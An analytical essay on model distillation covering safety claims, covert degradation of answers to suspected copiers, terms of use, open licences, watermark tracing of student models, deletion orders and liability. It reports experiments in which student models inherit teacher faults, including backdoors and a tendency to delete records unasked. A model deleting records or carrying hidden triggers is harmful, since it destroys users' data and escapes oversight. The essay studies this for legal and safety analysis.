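The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the safety case against copying. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry group whose members have a commercial interest in stopping copies. The brief warns that copiers can reproduce a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". It also says that models with distilled coding skills have learned "little, if any," of their teachers' safety training. It gives no measurements for either claim.

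A hosted model has two kinds of safeguard. Some are outside the model, such as request filters and account checks, and a student model cannot learn these from text. The other kind is the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. In experiments, student models trained on ordinary answers refused harmful requests about as often as expected from their base models, so the Forum's cautious wording is right.

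That does not make a copied model less safe than an equally capable model trained another way, since either developer has to add safeguards. To show that copying makes a model less safe, a researcher would need to train two copies of the same base model to equal ability at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, one from a teacher's outputs and the other by practice. If both then complied with the same share of harmful requests, the fault would lie with developers who skip safety training, whatever the source of the ability.

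Distillation could still matter because it is fast, and a developer that acquires a dangerous ability in weeks may have no safeguards ready for it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that companies have released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. It cites Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, as having distilled cyber capabilities from American models. Anyone with access to the released models can check whether their safeguards are proportionate, without knowing how the models got their abilities.

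White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that distillation lets copiers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Missing refusals alone do not support the charge of deliberate removal, because a model trained on another's outputs may never have learned to refuse. Kratsios also thought that copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are equally dangerous.

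### Altered answers and the people who use the student

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. As SecureWorld describes the advice, a provider might give shallower reasoning, reach the correct answer by another route or vary the style. It would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but not the account holder. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice covers only requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious.

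High confidence is difficult when copiers are rare. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers below 0.1 percent. Suppose a classifier has a rate of exactly 0.1 percent and catches 95 percent of copying requests, and that one request in 1,000 comes from a copier. Out of a million requests, it flags

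1,000 × 0.95 = 950 copying requests

999,000 × 0.001 = 999 legitimate ones

so more than half of the flagged requests are innocent. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's system can block legitimate requests and still charge for them. That is annoying, but the customer at least knows that something went wrong. A customer who receives a quietly weakened answer may act on it.

People who later use the student model are in a worse position because they did not copy anything, may never have heard of the teacher model, and cannot tell which of the student's behaviors come from altered answers. The teacher's developer owes them little just because its model was copied. It owes them more if it deliberately changes answers, because the change is meant to affect the student. The developer may restrict access to its model, but it should not give copiers deceptive answers that could harm the student's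 later users.

On this view, a provider may refuse, limit or shorten its answers, and may reword correct ones. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) showed that a teacher model can produce reasoning that is less useful for training while its own answers stay largely accurate. Inserting false medical advice or insecure code would be wrong even if only a copier saw it. Making the reasoning shallower falls between these cases, because an agent trained on a teacher's hurried work might also learn to skip checks, much as student models in the file-deletion experiment may have learned their teacher's haste.

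The copier bears most of the responsibility because it broke the rules, chose the training data and had every chance to test the student. But subtle alterations to the teacher's answers are meant to escape the copier's notice, and only the teacher's developer knows what they were. That developer could train a small student on altered answers before using the method, check it for new faults and keep a record of the changes. If it later learned that the alterations had made a student dangerous, it could warn the public about the fault without revealing which answers it had altered.

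### What the terms of use forbid

OpenAI's terms already forbade using its outputs to develop competing models when DeepSeek became famous, as Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported. The three largest American developers had similar rules in force in 2025.

| Company | What a customer may not do | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Business customers may train classifiers for their own use and fine-tune OpenAI's own models |
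| Anthropic | Use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model | Customers also may not help anyone else do so |
| Google (Gemini API) | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | A separate ban covers attempts to extract the model or its underlying data |

The duties in these terms of use depend on where the training data came from, but they protect the provider's business and have nothing to do with safety. A customer may train an internal classifier on GPT's outputs and keep it even if it inherited a bias, but breaches the terms by training a rival chatbot, even one safer than GPT. The terms do not require anyone to test a student model or preserve its teacher's refusals. The ban on training models that "compete" is also vague, because the provider's services can do almost anything.

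### Open licences that follow the outputs

Some licences for open models are meant to pass on a kind of safety duty. They allow training on the model's outputs but treat a model trained this way as a derivative, and anyone who distributes a derivative must hold that derivative's users to the original model's restrictions.

| Licence | May a developer train another model on the outputs? | Do the original's use restrictions follow the student? |
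|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own terms (Gemma 1 to 3) | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to make the student perform like Gemma |
| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | Yes | No, there are none |
| Llama 3 | No, except to improve Llama | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Yes, if a released student's name begins with "Llama" | Not clearly |
| RAIL (the BLOOM model) | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to make the student perform like the original |
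| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Yes, and DeepSeek expressly invites it | No, there are none |

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) list forbidden uses. BLOOM's version counts a model as a derivative even if its only link to BLOOM is training on synthetic data that BLOOM generated, and Gemma's older terms define derivatives in almost the same way. Both definitions depend on the developer's purpose. Gemma's terms cover a developer that uses Gemma's outputs to make another model perform like Gemma, but not one that accidentally collects a few of those outputs from the web.

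Llama's licence used to ban training other models on its outputs, but since version 3.1 it has mainly required credit. Meta's acceptable-use policy applies to the Llama models themselves. A model trained only on Llama's outputs contains no part of them, so the policy probably doesn't bind its users.

Two developers have dropped the licence restrictions that carried over to models trained on their models' outputs. DeepSeek first released V3 under a licence modelled on RAIL, then switched to MIT with the March 2025 update. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026. These changes free developers from the awkward obligation to track where every training example came from, but they also remove one of the few legal terms that applied to student models.

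The loss for safety is modest because the restrictions prohibited certain uses of a student model, such as fraud. They did not require its developer to look for a backdoor or check whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

### Outputs obtained from someone else

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Suppose an OpenAI customer publishes 10,000 of GPT's answers on a website, and a Chinese company collects them along with millions of other pages. If the customer published them to help a competitor, it may have broken its agreement with OpenAI, but the Chinese company never had one.

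OpenAI cannot easily claim ownership of the outputs instead, because its terms give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in them. American copyright law also does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. OpenAI might argue that the company knowingly induced the customer to break the terms, but it would need evidence of contact between them.

The OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found among its web pages fit this situation. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes the company as saying it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. If a supplier had used Claude to write such a dataset, Anthropic would have a claim against the supplier, but DeepSeek might not know Claude had been used. The companies in the advisory are in a different position if, as alleged, they opened or bought accounts themselves. Whoever opens an account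 accepts the terms, although an American company may struggle to enforce them in China.

Licences that follow the outputs have the same weakness, one step later. They reach a student's users only if every distributor passes the terms on. If each one did so 90 percent of the time, the terms would survive a chain of eight steps, the longest that Adhikesaven and colleagues found, in only

0.9⁸ = 43%

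of cases.

### Proving that a student learned from a teacher

Even when a contract applies, the owner of the teacher model has to show that the student model was trained on the teacher's outputs. Nolan (2025) noted in *Fortune* that OpenAI might struggle to prove this against DeepSeek without access to DeepSeek's internal data. Watermarking the teacher's outputs is one way to prove it without that access.

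The usual method, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" at each position. The model then picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. If T is the number of tokens examined, p the share of the vocabulary that is green and g the number of green tokens found, the test is

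z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Text without the watermark should give a z near zero.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to student models. A model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for green tokens, even without being given the key. This is the same sort of transfer as the owl preference in number sequences, except that the teacher's owner planted the hidden pattern to detect it later.

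Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a suspected student chooses green tokens 52 percent of the time. In 10,000 tokens that makes 5,200, and

z = (5,200 − 5,000) / √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 200 / 50 = 4

Chance alone would produce a score this high about once in 32,000 tests. With only 1,000 tokens, the same 52 percent gives a z of 1.26, and chance would produce a score at least that high one time in ten, so detecting a weak trace takes a lot of text. An investigator who tested 1,000 innocent models and accused every one with a z above 1.64 would make about 50 false accusations, but with a threshold of 4 would probably make none.

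The formula assumes that each token is separate evidence, but models repeat phrases, and counting the same phrase a hundred times would inflate the score. Sander and colleagues therefore counted each combination of a token and its context only once. They could detect training on watermarked text with a false-positive probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was watermarked.

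Watermarks are harder to detect when the marked text is a small part of the pretraining data. Sander and colleagues (2025) watermarked the questions of public benchmarks and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with a billion weights. When the leaked questions had raised a model's score on one science test by 5 points, the watermark test detected them with a false-positive probability of about one in 1,000. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a student's developer can remove an inherited watermark and keep most of what the student learned. A high z is therefore good evidence that a student was trained on the teacher's text, but a low z doesn't rule this out.

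Without a watermark, investigators have to rely on style. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a student model's teacher can be identified from a short list of candidates. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence, but students did pick up their teachers' preferred patterns of grammar. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), by Bitton, Bitton and Nisan of the detection company Copyleaks, uses three classifiers trained to recognise text from four families of models. It counts a match only when all three agree, and reports a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent. The classifiers attributed 74.2 percent of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI's models, but almost none of the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4 to any of the four families.

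The classifiers' low error rate does not show why R1 resembles GPT. It measures how often the classifiers mistake one known model family for another, not how often a model sounds like GPT without having been distilled from it. The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data could explain at least part of the resemblance.

A developer that wants to avoid such trouble can screen its data before training. *SynthSentry* compares a collection with older human text on three measures: how varied its vocabulary is, how many rare phrases it contains, and how much its predictability varies across three small language models. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and sets the threshold to match. In tests, a simple way of setting the threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, while a corrected method came close to the target. The tool is designed for cases where nobody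 is trying to hide the synthetic text. A buyer could use a positive result to question a supplier, but the result does not show which model wrote the text, so an American company could not use it to prove that the text came from Claude.

A watermark can show which model was the teacher, but not how the teacher's text reached the student. The teacher's owner would still need account records to show that the student's developer collected the text itself and was therefore bound by the terms of use. The route matters much less for safety testing. A tester who knows that Claude was the teacher can look for Claude's known faults in the student, whether the developer collected the answers through its own accounts or found them on a public website.

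## Orders to delete models built on unlawful data

Terms of use bind only the customers who accept them, and people who break them rarely lose a finished model. A regulator can make a company delete a model because it was built on unlawful data, even if the model works well. This is the clearest existing duty that depends on a model's origin. However, neither the best-known American order nor the main European opinion addresses a student model trained on the unlawful model's outputs.

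### The Everalbum order

Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of deceiving those customers. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product" and confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. The term meant "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company had collected from Ever's users, including photographs of their faces. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had complied, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

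Earlier settlements with Google and Facebook had let the companies keep models built on improperly obtained data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum terms an "important course correction", as Harvard's JOLT Digest reported.

Suppose Everalbum had used its model to label a million new photographs and then trained a student on the labeled photographs. On a broad reading of "using", the company developed the student partly using the Ever photographs, because the labels depended on them. On a narrow reading, it used only the new photographs and their labels.

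The wording slightly favours the narrow reading. The order defines a face embedding, a list of numbers that represents a face, as data "derived in whole or in part from" an image. In its earlier Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC ordered the deletion of algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" Facebook users' data. Both phrases fit an indirect connection better than "developed using" does. The agreement also rules out using any interpretation from outside its text to vary the order's terms, so the FTC could not easily broaden the definition by citing the order's general purpose.

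The student would more easily fall under the deletion order if it had been trained on embeddings that the model computed from Ever users' photographs. Each embedding would describe a user's face, so the student would depend much more directly on the users' biometric information.

But the order binds only Everalbum, its successors, its staff and agents, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An unrelated company that had bought labels from Everalbum and trained its own student model on them would have had no duty to delete that model, even if it met the definition.

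### Later American settlements

The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in its shops, went further because it could involve outside companies. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any "algorithms or other products" developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. Whether it would cover a student model trained only on such an algorithm's outputs again depends on what "developed" from the images means.

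The FTC has since become less willing to demand deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 30 March, forbids OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but does not require anyone to delete photos or models.

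On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney did not require deletion either (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Under the previous chair, Lina Khan, the agency often demanded deletion.

The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company deleted the photos. In April it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). That statement does not cover whether any customer had trained a model on the deleted models' outputs. The Next Web also reports that nobody knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

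Copyright cases have so far focused more on files than on models. In its 2025 settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but not the models it had trained. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use and that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the authors had little basis for demanding that Anthropic destroy the models.

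### The European opinion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has considered the consequences when a controller unlawfully trains a model on this data.

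Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an authority can fine the controller or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing that part is impossible, the authority may order the controller to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. It must first consider whether the measure is proportionate, given the risk to the people concerned, the cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. The order against Everalbum had no such test and required deletion even where the users' photographs had contributed only slightly to a model.

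The opinion distinguishes three scenarios for the model's later use.

| Scenario | Does the model still contain personal data? | Who uses it later? | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The developer | Depends on the case; an order to delete the data also prevents its later use |
| 2 | Yes | Another controller | Depends on the case, including whether the new controller checked the model's origin |
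| 3 | No, because the developer made the model anonymous | Either | None, though an authority can still act against the original training |

A model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set, by examining its weights or by asking it questions, is insignificant. The assessment must cover every method that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer cannot simply declare its model anonymous, and authorities may expect stronger tests for a public model than for one that only a few employees can use.

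*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explains how to assess whether a model is anonymous. Warning signs include duplicated records, rare individuals in the data and a large model trained on little data. In most cases the developer must also try to extract personal data by attacking the model. If someone later extracts data from a supposedly anonymous model, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or remove the model.

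In the second scenario, the later user must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. The user should consider where the data came from, including whether it came from a breach, and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The check should be more thorough when using the model poses greater risks to the people whose data was used to train it. For high-risk AI systems, the provider's declaration of compliance with data protection law can count as evidence but is not conclusive.

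A later user's legal basis for using the data is often "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the user's interest against the rights of the people concerned. The unlawful training is a factor in that assessment, as are safeguards such as filters that stop the model from revealing personal data.

### A student that never received the data

The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, but a student model can meet that condition without being trained on the original dataset. If a teacher model's output states that a named person has a certain illness, that output is personal data even if the claim is fabricated, because the EDPB counts inaccurate information inferred by a model as personal data. A developer that trains a student on that output is using personal data and needs its own legal basis.

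If the teacher's outputs contain nothing about identifiable people, such as solutions to mathematics problems, training on them does not bring the student under the GDPR. This holds even if the teacher learned to solve the problems partly from unlawful data. The EU rule therefore depends mainly on whether the model itself contains personal data. Only if it does will the data's unlawful origin affect what the model's user must check and justify.

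It is difficult to test whether a student model contains personal data. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research and official guidance, stresses that a model is not the same as its training data, because it may fail to memorise a record or may generate information the data never contained. So even if the teacher's outputs included a person's name, the student may not have memorised it. Auditors usually plant invented records in the training data and check whether the model reveals them, but only a party that controls the training can do this.

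### From the photographs to model C

Suppose company X trains model A, a face recognition model, on photographs it collected unlawfully. Company Y runs A on other, lawfully obtained photographs and trains model B on A's outputs. Some of those outputs identify people A learned to recognize from the unlawful photographs. Company Z then trains model C on B's outputs in the same way.

| Model | An order against X worded like Everalbum's | The EDPB's opinion |
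|---|---|---|
| A | X must delete it | An authority can order X to erase it if that is proportionate; later use falls under scenario 1 or 2 unless A is anonymous |
| B | Y has no duty; if X had trained B itself, the definition might cover it | Y has used personal data and needs its own legal basis; B needs its own anonymity test |
| C | Z has no duty, and the definition fits C even less well | The same applies to Z and C if B's answers named those people |

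The opinion clearly lets an authority examine B and C separately from A, but it does not settle how far their developers must investigate A. The second scenario concerns a company that acquires a model from someone else. Y acquired only A's answers, but the same reasoning should apply, because every controller must show that its own use of personal data is lawful. If a court had already found that X broke the law, Y could hardly ignore the ruling. Z may never have heard of A, and the opinion leaves open whether Z must find out what A was trained on.

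The GDPR applies to C if C can identify someone in the unlawful photographs, even though two other models stand in between. If B only estimates ages and reveals nothing about the people in those photographs, C cannot learn their identities from B. But B may still pass on other faults. If A makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people because few appeared in the photographs, B could copy those mistakes and still pass the anonymity test.

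Deleting A would not change B, which has its own weights. The GDPR requires a controller that erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that a company offering a model only as a service needs to update it only on its own computers. That is true of the weights, but Y received personal data in A's answers, so X should arguably also have to notify Y.

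Notifying the holders of copies is difficult even when a company distributes the weights. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends giving users an updated model, encouraging them to delete older versions and, if necessary, requiring them by contract to use only the current one. But updating A would not change B. Y would have to retrain B without the offending answers, which it could do only if it had kept track of which answers came from A.

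The CNIL also runs a public tool that traces a model's ancestors and descendants on Hugging Face, so that people can find other models that may have kept their data. CNIL's *AI* (2026) describes links created by modifying, fine-tuning or combining models, but does not mention training on another model's outputs. The audit by Adhikesaven and colleagues found far more links through training data than through weights, so the tool may miss many student models.

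### Laundering data through a model

If deletion orders covered only the first model, a company could keep the benefit of unlawful data by training a student model on the first model's outputs. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to delete its models. In that time, it could have used one of them to label lawfully obtained photographs, trained a student on the labels and then deleted the original. If the order didn't cover the student, Everalbum could have truthfully sworn that it had complied, even though the student retained much of what the original had learned from the unlawful photographs.

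Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared deleting models to making companies give up money they had gained by deception, according to the law firm Weil (2021). If a company deletes a teacher model but keeps a student model that preserves most of the teacher's commercial value, it keeps most of its gain, which defeats the purpose of the remedy.

Weil likens the Everalbum order to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which American criminal courts exclude evidence that the police found through an unlawful search. But courts admit such evidence if its connection to the search is weak enough or the police also found it independently. The comparison therefore supports following the chain from unlawful data to later models only part of the way.

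An order that followed the chain without limit would reach innocent companies. Suppose a tenth of A's training photographs were unlawful, A's answers made up a tenth of B's training data, and B's answers made up a tenth of C's. As a rough measure, the unlawful photographs' share in C is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Everalbum's definition sets no minimum share, so on the broad reading it could cover C. If one widely used chatbot had been trained on unlawful data, the definition could also cover almost any model trained on the current web.

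A minimum share would not solve the problem, because a small share can have a large effect. For example, a handful of censored answers about Taiwan had a large effect on a Qwen model. Other traits fade or vanish along a chain of models, as the owl preference did in some lineages. No available test measures how much of C's ability came from the photographs, and it is often difficult to prove even that A was one of C's teachers.

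Deleting C could also be out of proportion to the harm. The CNIL accepts that the developer of a large language model may in principle refuse a public figure's request for erasure because retraining costs too much. It expects more from the developer of an insurance model that reveals how a private person's claim was settled. By the same reasoning, an authority should hesitate to destroy C over a trace that reveals nothing private about anyone, but should insist on a remedy if C reveals someone's private information.

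The laundering argument is much stronger against X than against Z. X broke the law and knows which models it trained on A's answers, so a regulator could use X's records instead of a technical test. An order against X could expressly cover those answers, any dataset made from them, and every student model that X or its affiliates trained on them. Such wording is practical, since New York's original distillation clause expressly included a larger model's output.

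Y and Z should have to act when they know, or could easily find out, that a model in the chain was built on unlawful data. If their duties depended only on what they knew, they would have a reason not to ask. The EDPB's requirement to check a model's origin reduces that incentive, and authorities could extend it to companies that buy a model's answers for training. The check could start with the immediate teacher model and go further back when the new model will handle sensitive information, such as faces or medical records.

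## Who is liable when a distilled model causes harm

Deletion orders protect the people whose data went into a model, but someone injured by a model needs compensation. To get it, they have to find a company that is legally required to pay.

Suppose firm A sells access to a teacher model that tends to delete records when a user asks it to tidy up. Firm B trains a student model on A's outputs, and firm C builds the student into an app that tracks people's medicines. A customer asks the app to tidy her list. It deletes the entry for a dose she has already taken, as A's model would have done, so she takes the dose again and ends up in hospital.

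She can probably recover her losses from B or C. Her claim against A is much weaker, in Europe and in the United States.

### The app and the student under the new EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). No court has applied the new rules yet.

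Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's phone or on the seller's servers, and its developer is the manufacturer, so C is the manufacturer of the app. B's student is a component, a term that covers any tangible or intangible item that becomes part of a product or connects to it. B is liable if a defect in the student made the app defective, and C is liable for the app as a whole, including the student. The customer can claim the full amount from either firm.

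A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A medicine tracker that deletes doses would very probably be defective, and a warning in the manual would not change that. B and C also cannot avoid liability by saying that they did not expect the behaviour. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

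The preamble also lets a court treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That makes sense for two copies of B's student, which have identical weights, but little sense for A's model and B's, because even students trained on the same records have deleted files at very different rates.

The customer can recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. The directive also covers private data that she cannot restore for free. It does not cover business data, purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination, so a gender bias that a student model inherited would not by itself give anyone a claim under these rules.

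If B were a university laboratory that released the student as free software, outside any commercial activity, the directive would not apply to B. C would still be liable for using it in a commercial product. A company that gives a model away to attract customers is less likely to qualify for this exception, because commercial supply can be free of charge. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) takes the same view of free tools on company websites, though with some doubt. A restrictive licence could also rule out the exception, since the directive's preamble describes free software as software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute.

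If B started from another company's base model, B may be liable as a manufacturer. This liability applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Unless product-safety rules set a different test, the change must go beyond what the original manufacturer's risk assessment foresaw and either raise the risk or alter the hazard. Fine-tuning could qualify even if it uses far less compute than the AI Act's one-third criterion. But training on the outputs of A's model leaves that model's weights unchanged, so B has not modified it.

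### Component or mere information

In this example, C's app never contacts A's model, and A contributed only the answers used to train the student. A's service would be a component of the app if the app sent every request to A's model.

A would argue that those answers are information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. The preamble's examples are the contents of media files and e-books, and mere source code. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) also concludes that digital data other than software is not a product, with an exception for manufacturing files. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to print in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that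 the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The customer would reply that B used A's answers as material rather than as advice, feeding them to a machine that turned them into a product, much as a 3D printer turns a design file into an object. The directive treats such design files as products. A component can also be intangible and need not itself be a product, because some digital services count as components.

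A has the better argument. The directive's exception covers only files for making tangible things, and lawmakers could have added training data. A could also argue that the student does not contain A's answers and that each answer was harmless. Even if the answers were a component, A would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from B's design of the student. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU.

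The customer could avoid the question by suing A over the teacher. The directive covers software such as A's model, and it protects anyone injured by a defective product, not just its buyers. She would argue that the teacher's defect caused her injury through the student. A would answer that a court should judge its model by how customers use it, not by what another firm makes from its answers. But courts must consider any reasonably foreseeable use, and A would struggle to call distillation unforeseeable if its own terms forbid it. This theory is untested. If A placed its model on the market before 9 December 2026, the old directive would govern the claim, and lawyers long disputed whether that directive covered software.

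### Proving the link from teacher to injury

The customer normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which the law firm Freshfields expects could include algorithms and training data. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely, but the defendant can rebut this presumption.

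These rules help her less against A. A defendant has to disclose only evidence at its own disposal, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If she sues C alone, C may have no records of how B trained the student. The presumption of causation covers the link between a product's defect and the damage, but it does not expressly cover the link between a fault in the teacher and a fault in the student. A court might still treat the whole chain as one link if she sued A over the teacher.

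Experiments could supply some of the missing proof. In the April results of Dang and colleagues, the deletion rate was 100 percent for the biased teacher's student and about 25 percent for the control. On those figures, the share of deletions due to the teacher's bias is

(100 − 25) / 100 = 75%

American courts often use this kind of calculation in toxic-substance cases, where the claimant must show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the illness. A share above 50 percent supports the claim. But the customer would need a similar comparison for A's model and B's data. That comparison could clear A if a control student learned the fault without the teacher, as some did in the backdoor experiments.

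### Unfinished national laws

Each EU country must put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. At least five have done so. Reed Smith lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had not finished.

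A customer in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to products placed on the market from 9 December.

The outcome of a case about a hidden fault could depend on the country. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence should fail for the deletion habit, which a test with ambiguous tasks would reveal, but it might work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

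The directive leaves negligence claims to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament is divided over whether to revive such rules. Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member argues that the AI Act is enough.

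### American law and the maker of the original

In the United States, the customer could sue for negligence or product liability. For negligence, she must show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that her injury was a foreseeable result. A product liability claim does not always require proof of carelessness.

The principle that applies to C comes from *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which New York's highest court held a carmaker responsible for a defective wheel it had bought from another manufacturer, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. C likewise bought the student model and could have checked whether the model deleted doses. B owed similar care when it made the student, and the customer can sue B without having a contract with it.

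American courts have also distinguished products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design. The judge also let a claim continue against Google as an alleged component manufacturer. But the plaintiffs alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app, whereas A only answered B's requests.

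A drug case is closer to A's situation. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), California's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim against the maker of a brand-name drug, even though the patient had taken another company's generic copy. The brand-name maker wrote the warning label, and federal law required the generic's label to match it. Courts in most other states have rejected such claims. A has a stronger defense than Novartis did, because no law forced B to reproduce A's model and B was free to test and correct its own. None of these cases involved one model trained on another's outputs, so they are only analogies.

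B's training and C's sale come between A's conduct and the injury, but intervening acts do not normally protect an earlier party if they were foreseeable. A plainly foresees distillation if its terms prohibit it, but the customer must also show that A should have foreseen that a fault could survive distillation and injure someone. The experiments published since 2025 make this easier to show. A court might still decline to impose a duty, because A cannot control what B builds and could otherwise owe compensation to millions of strangers.

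### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for legislators, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. Air Canada made a similar argument to a British Columbia tribunal, calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.

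The law covers B, which developed the student, and C, which used it. It covers A only if the customer alleges that the teacher caused her injury. The law does not create liability, so she still has to prove negligence or a defect. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* also allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Subliminal learning could make it hard to tell a barred defence from a permitted one. Suppose B says that its student model learned to delete records even though its training data contained no deletions. The law bars this argument if B means that the student is to blame rather than B, but a court can hear it if B means that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the behaviour. The same experiments would support both versions.

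### Four changes to the facts

| Change | EU directive | American negligence law |
|---|---|---|
| A knew of the fault | Little difference, since liability does not depend on knowledge | A much stronger claim against A |
| B skipped testing | B is liable with or without tests | Strong evidence against B |
| B broke A's terms | The terms do not bind the customer | Helps A somewhat, but shows that it foresaw distillation |
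| The fault arose only in B's training | A is not liable | A is not liable |

If A knew that its model deleted records but sold access to it without a warning, the customer could point to A's failure to warn. Her claim would be even stronger if A had deliberately weakened the model's answers to suspected copiers and the change had caused the fault.

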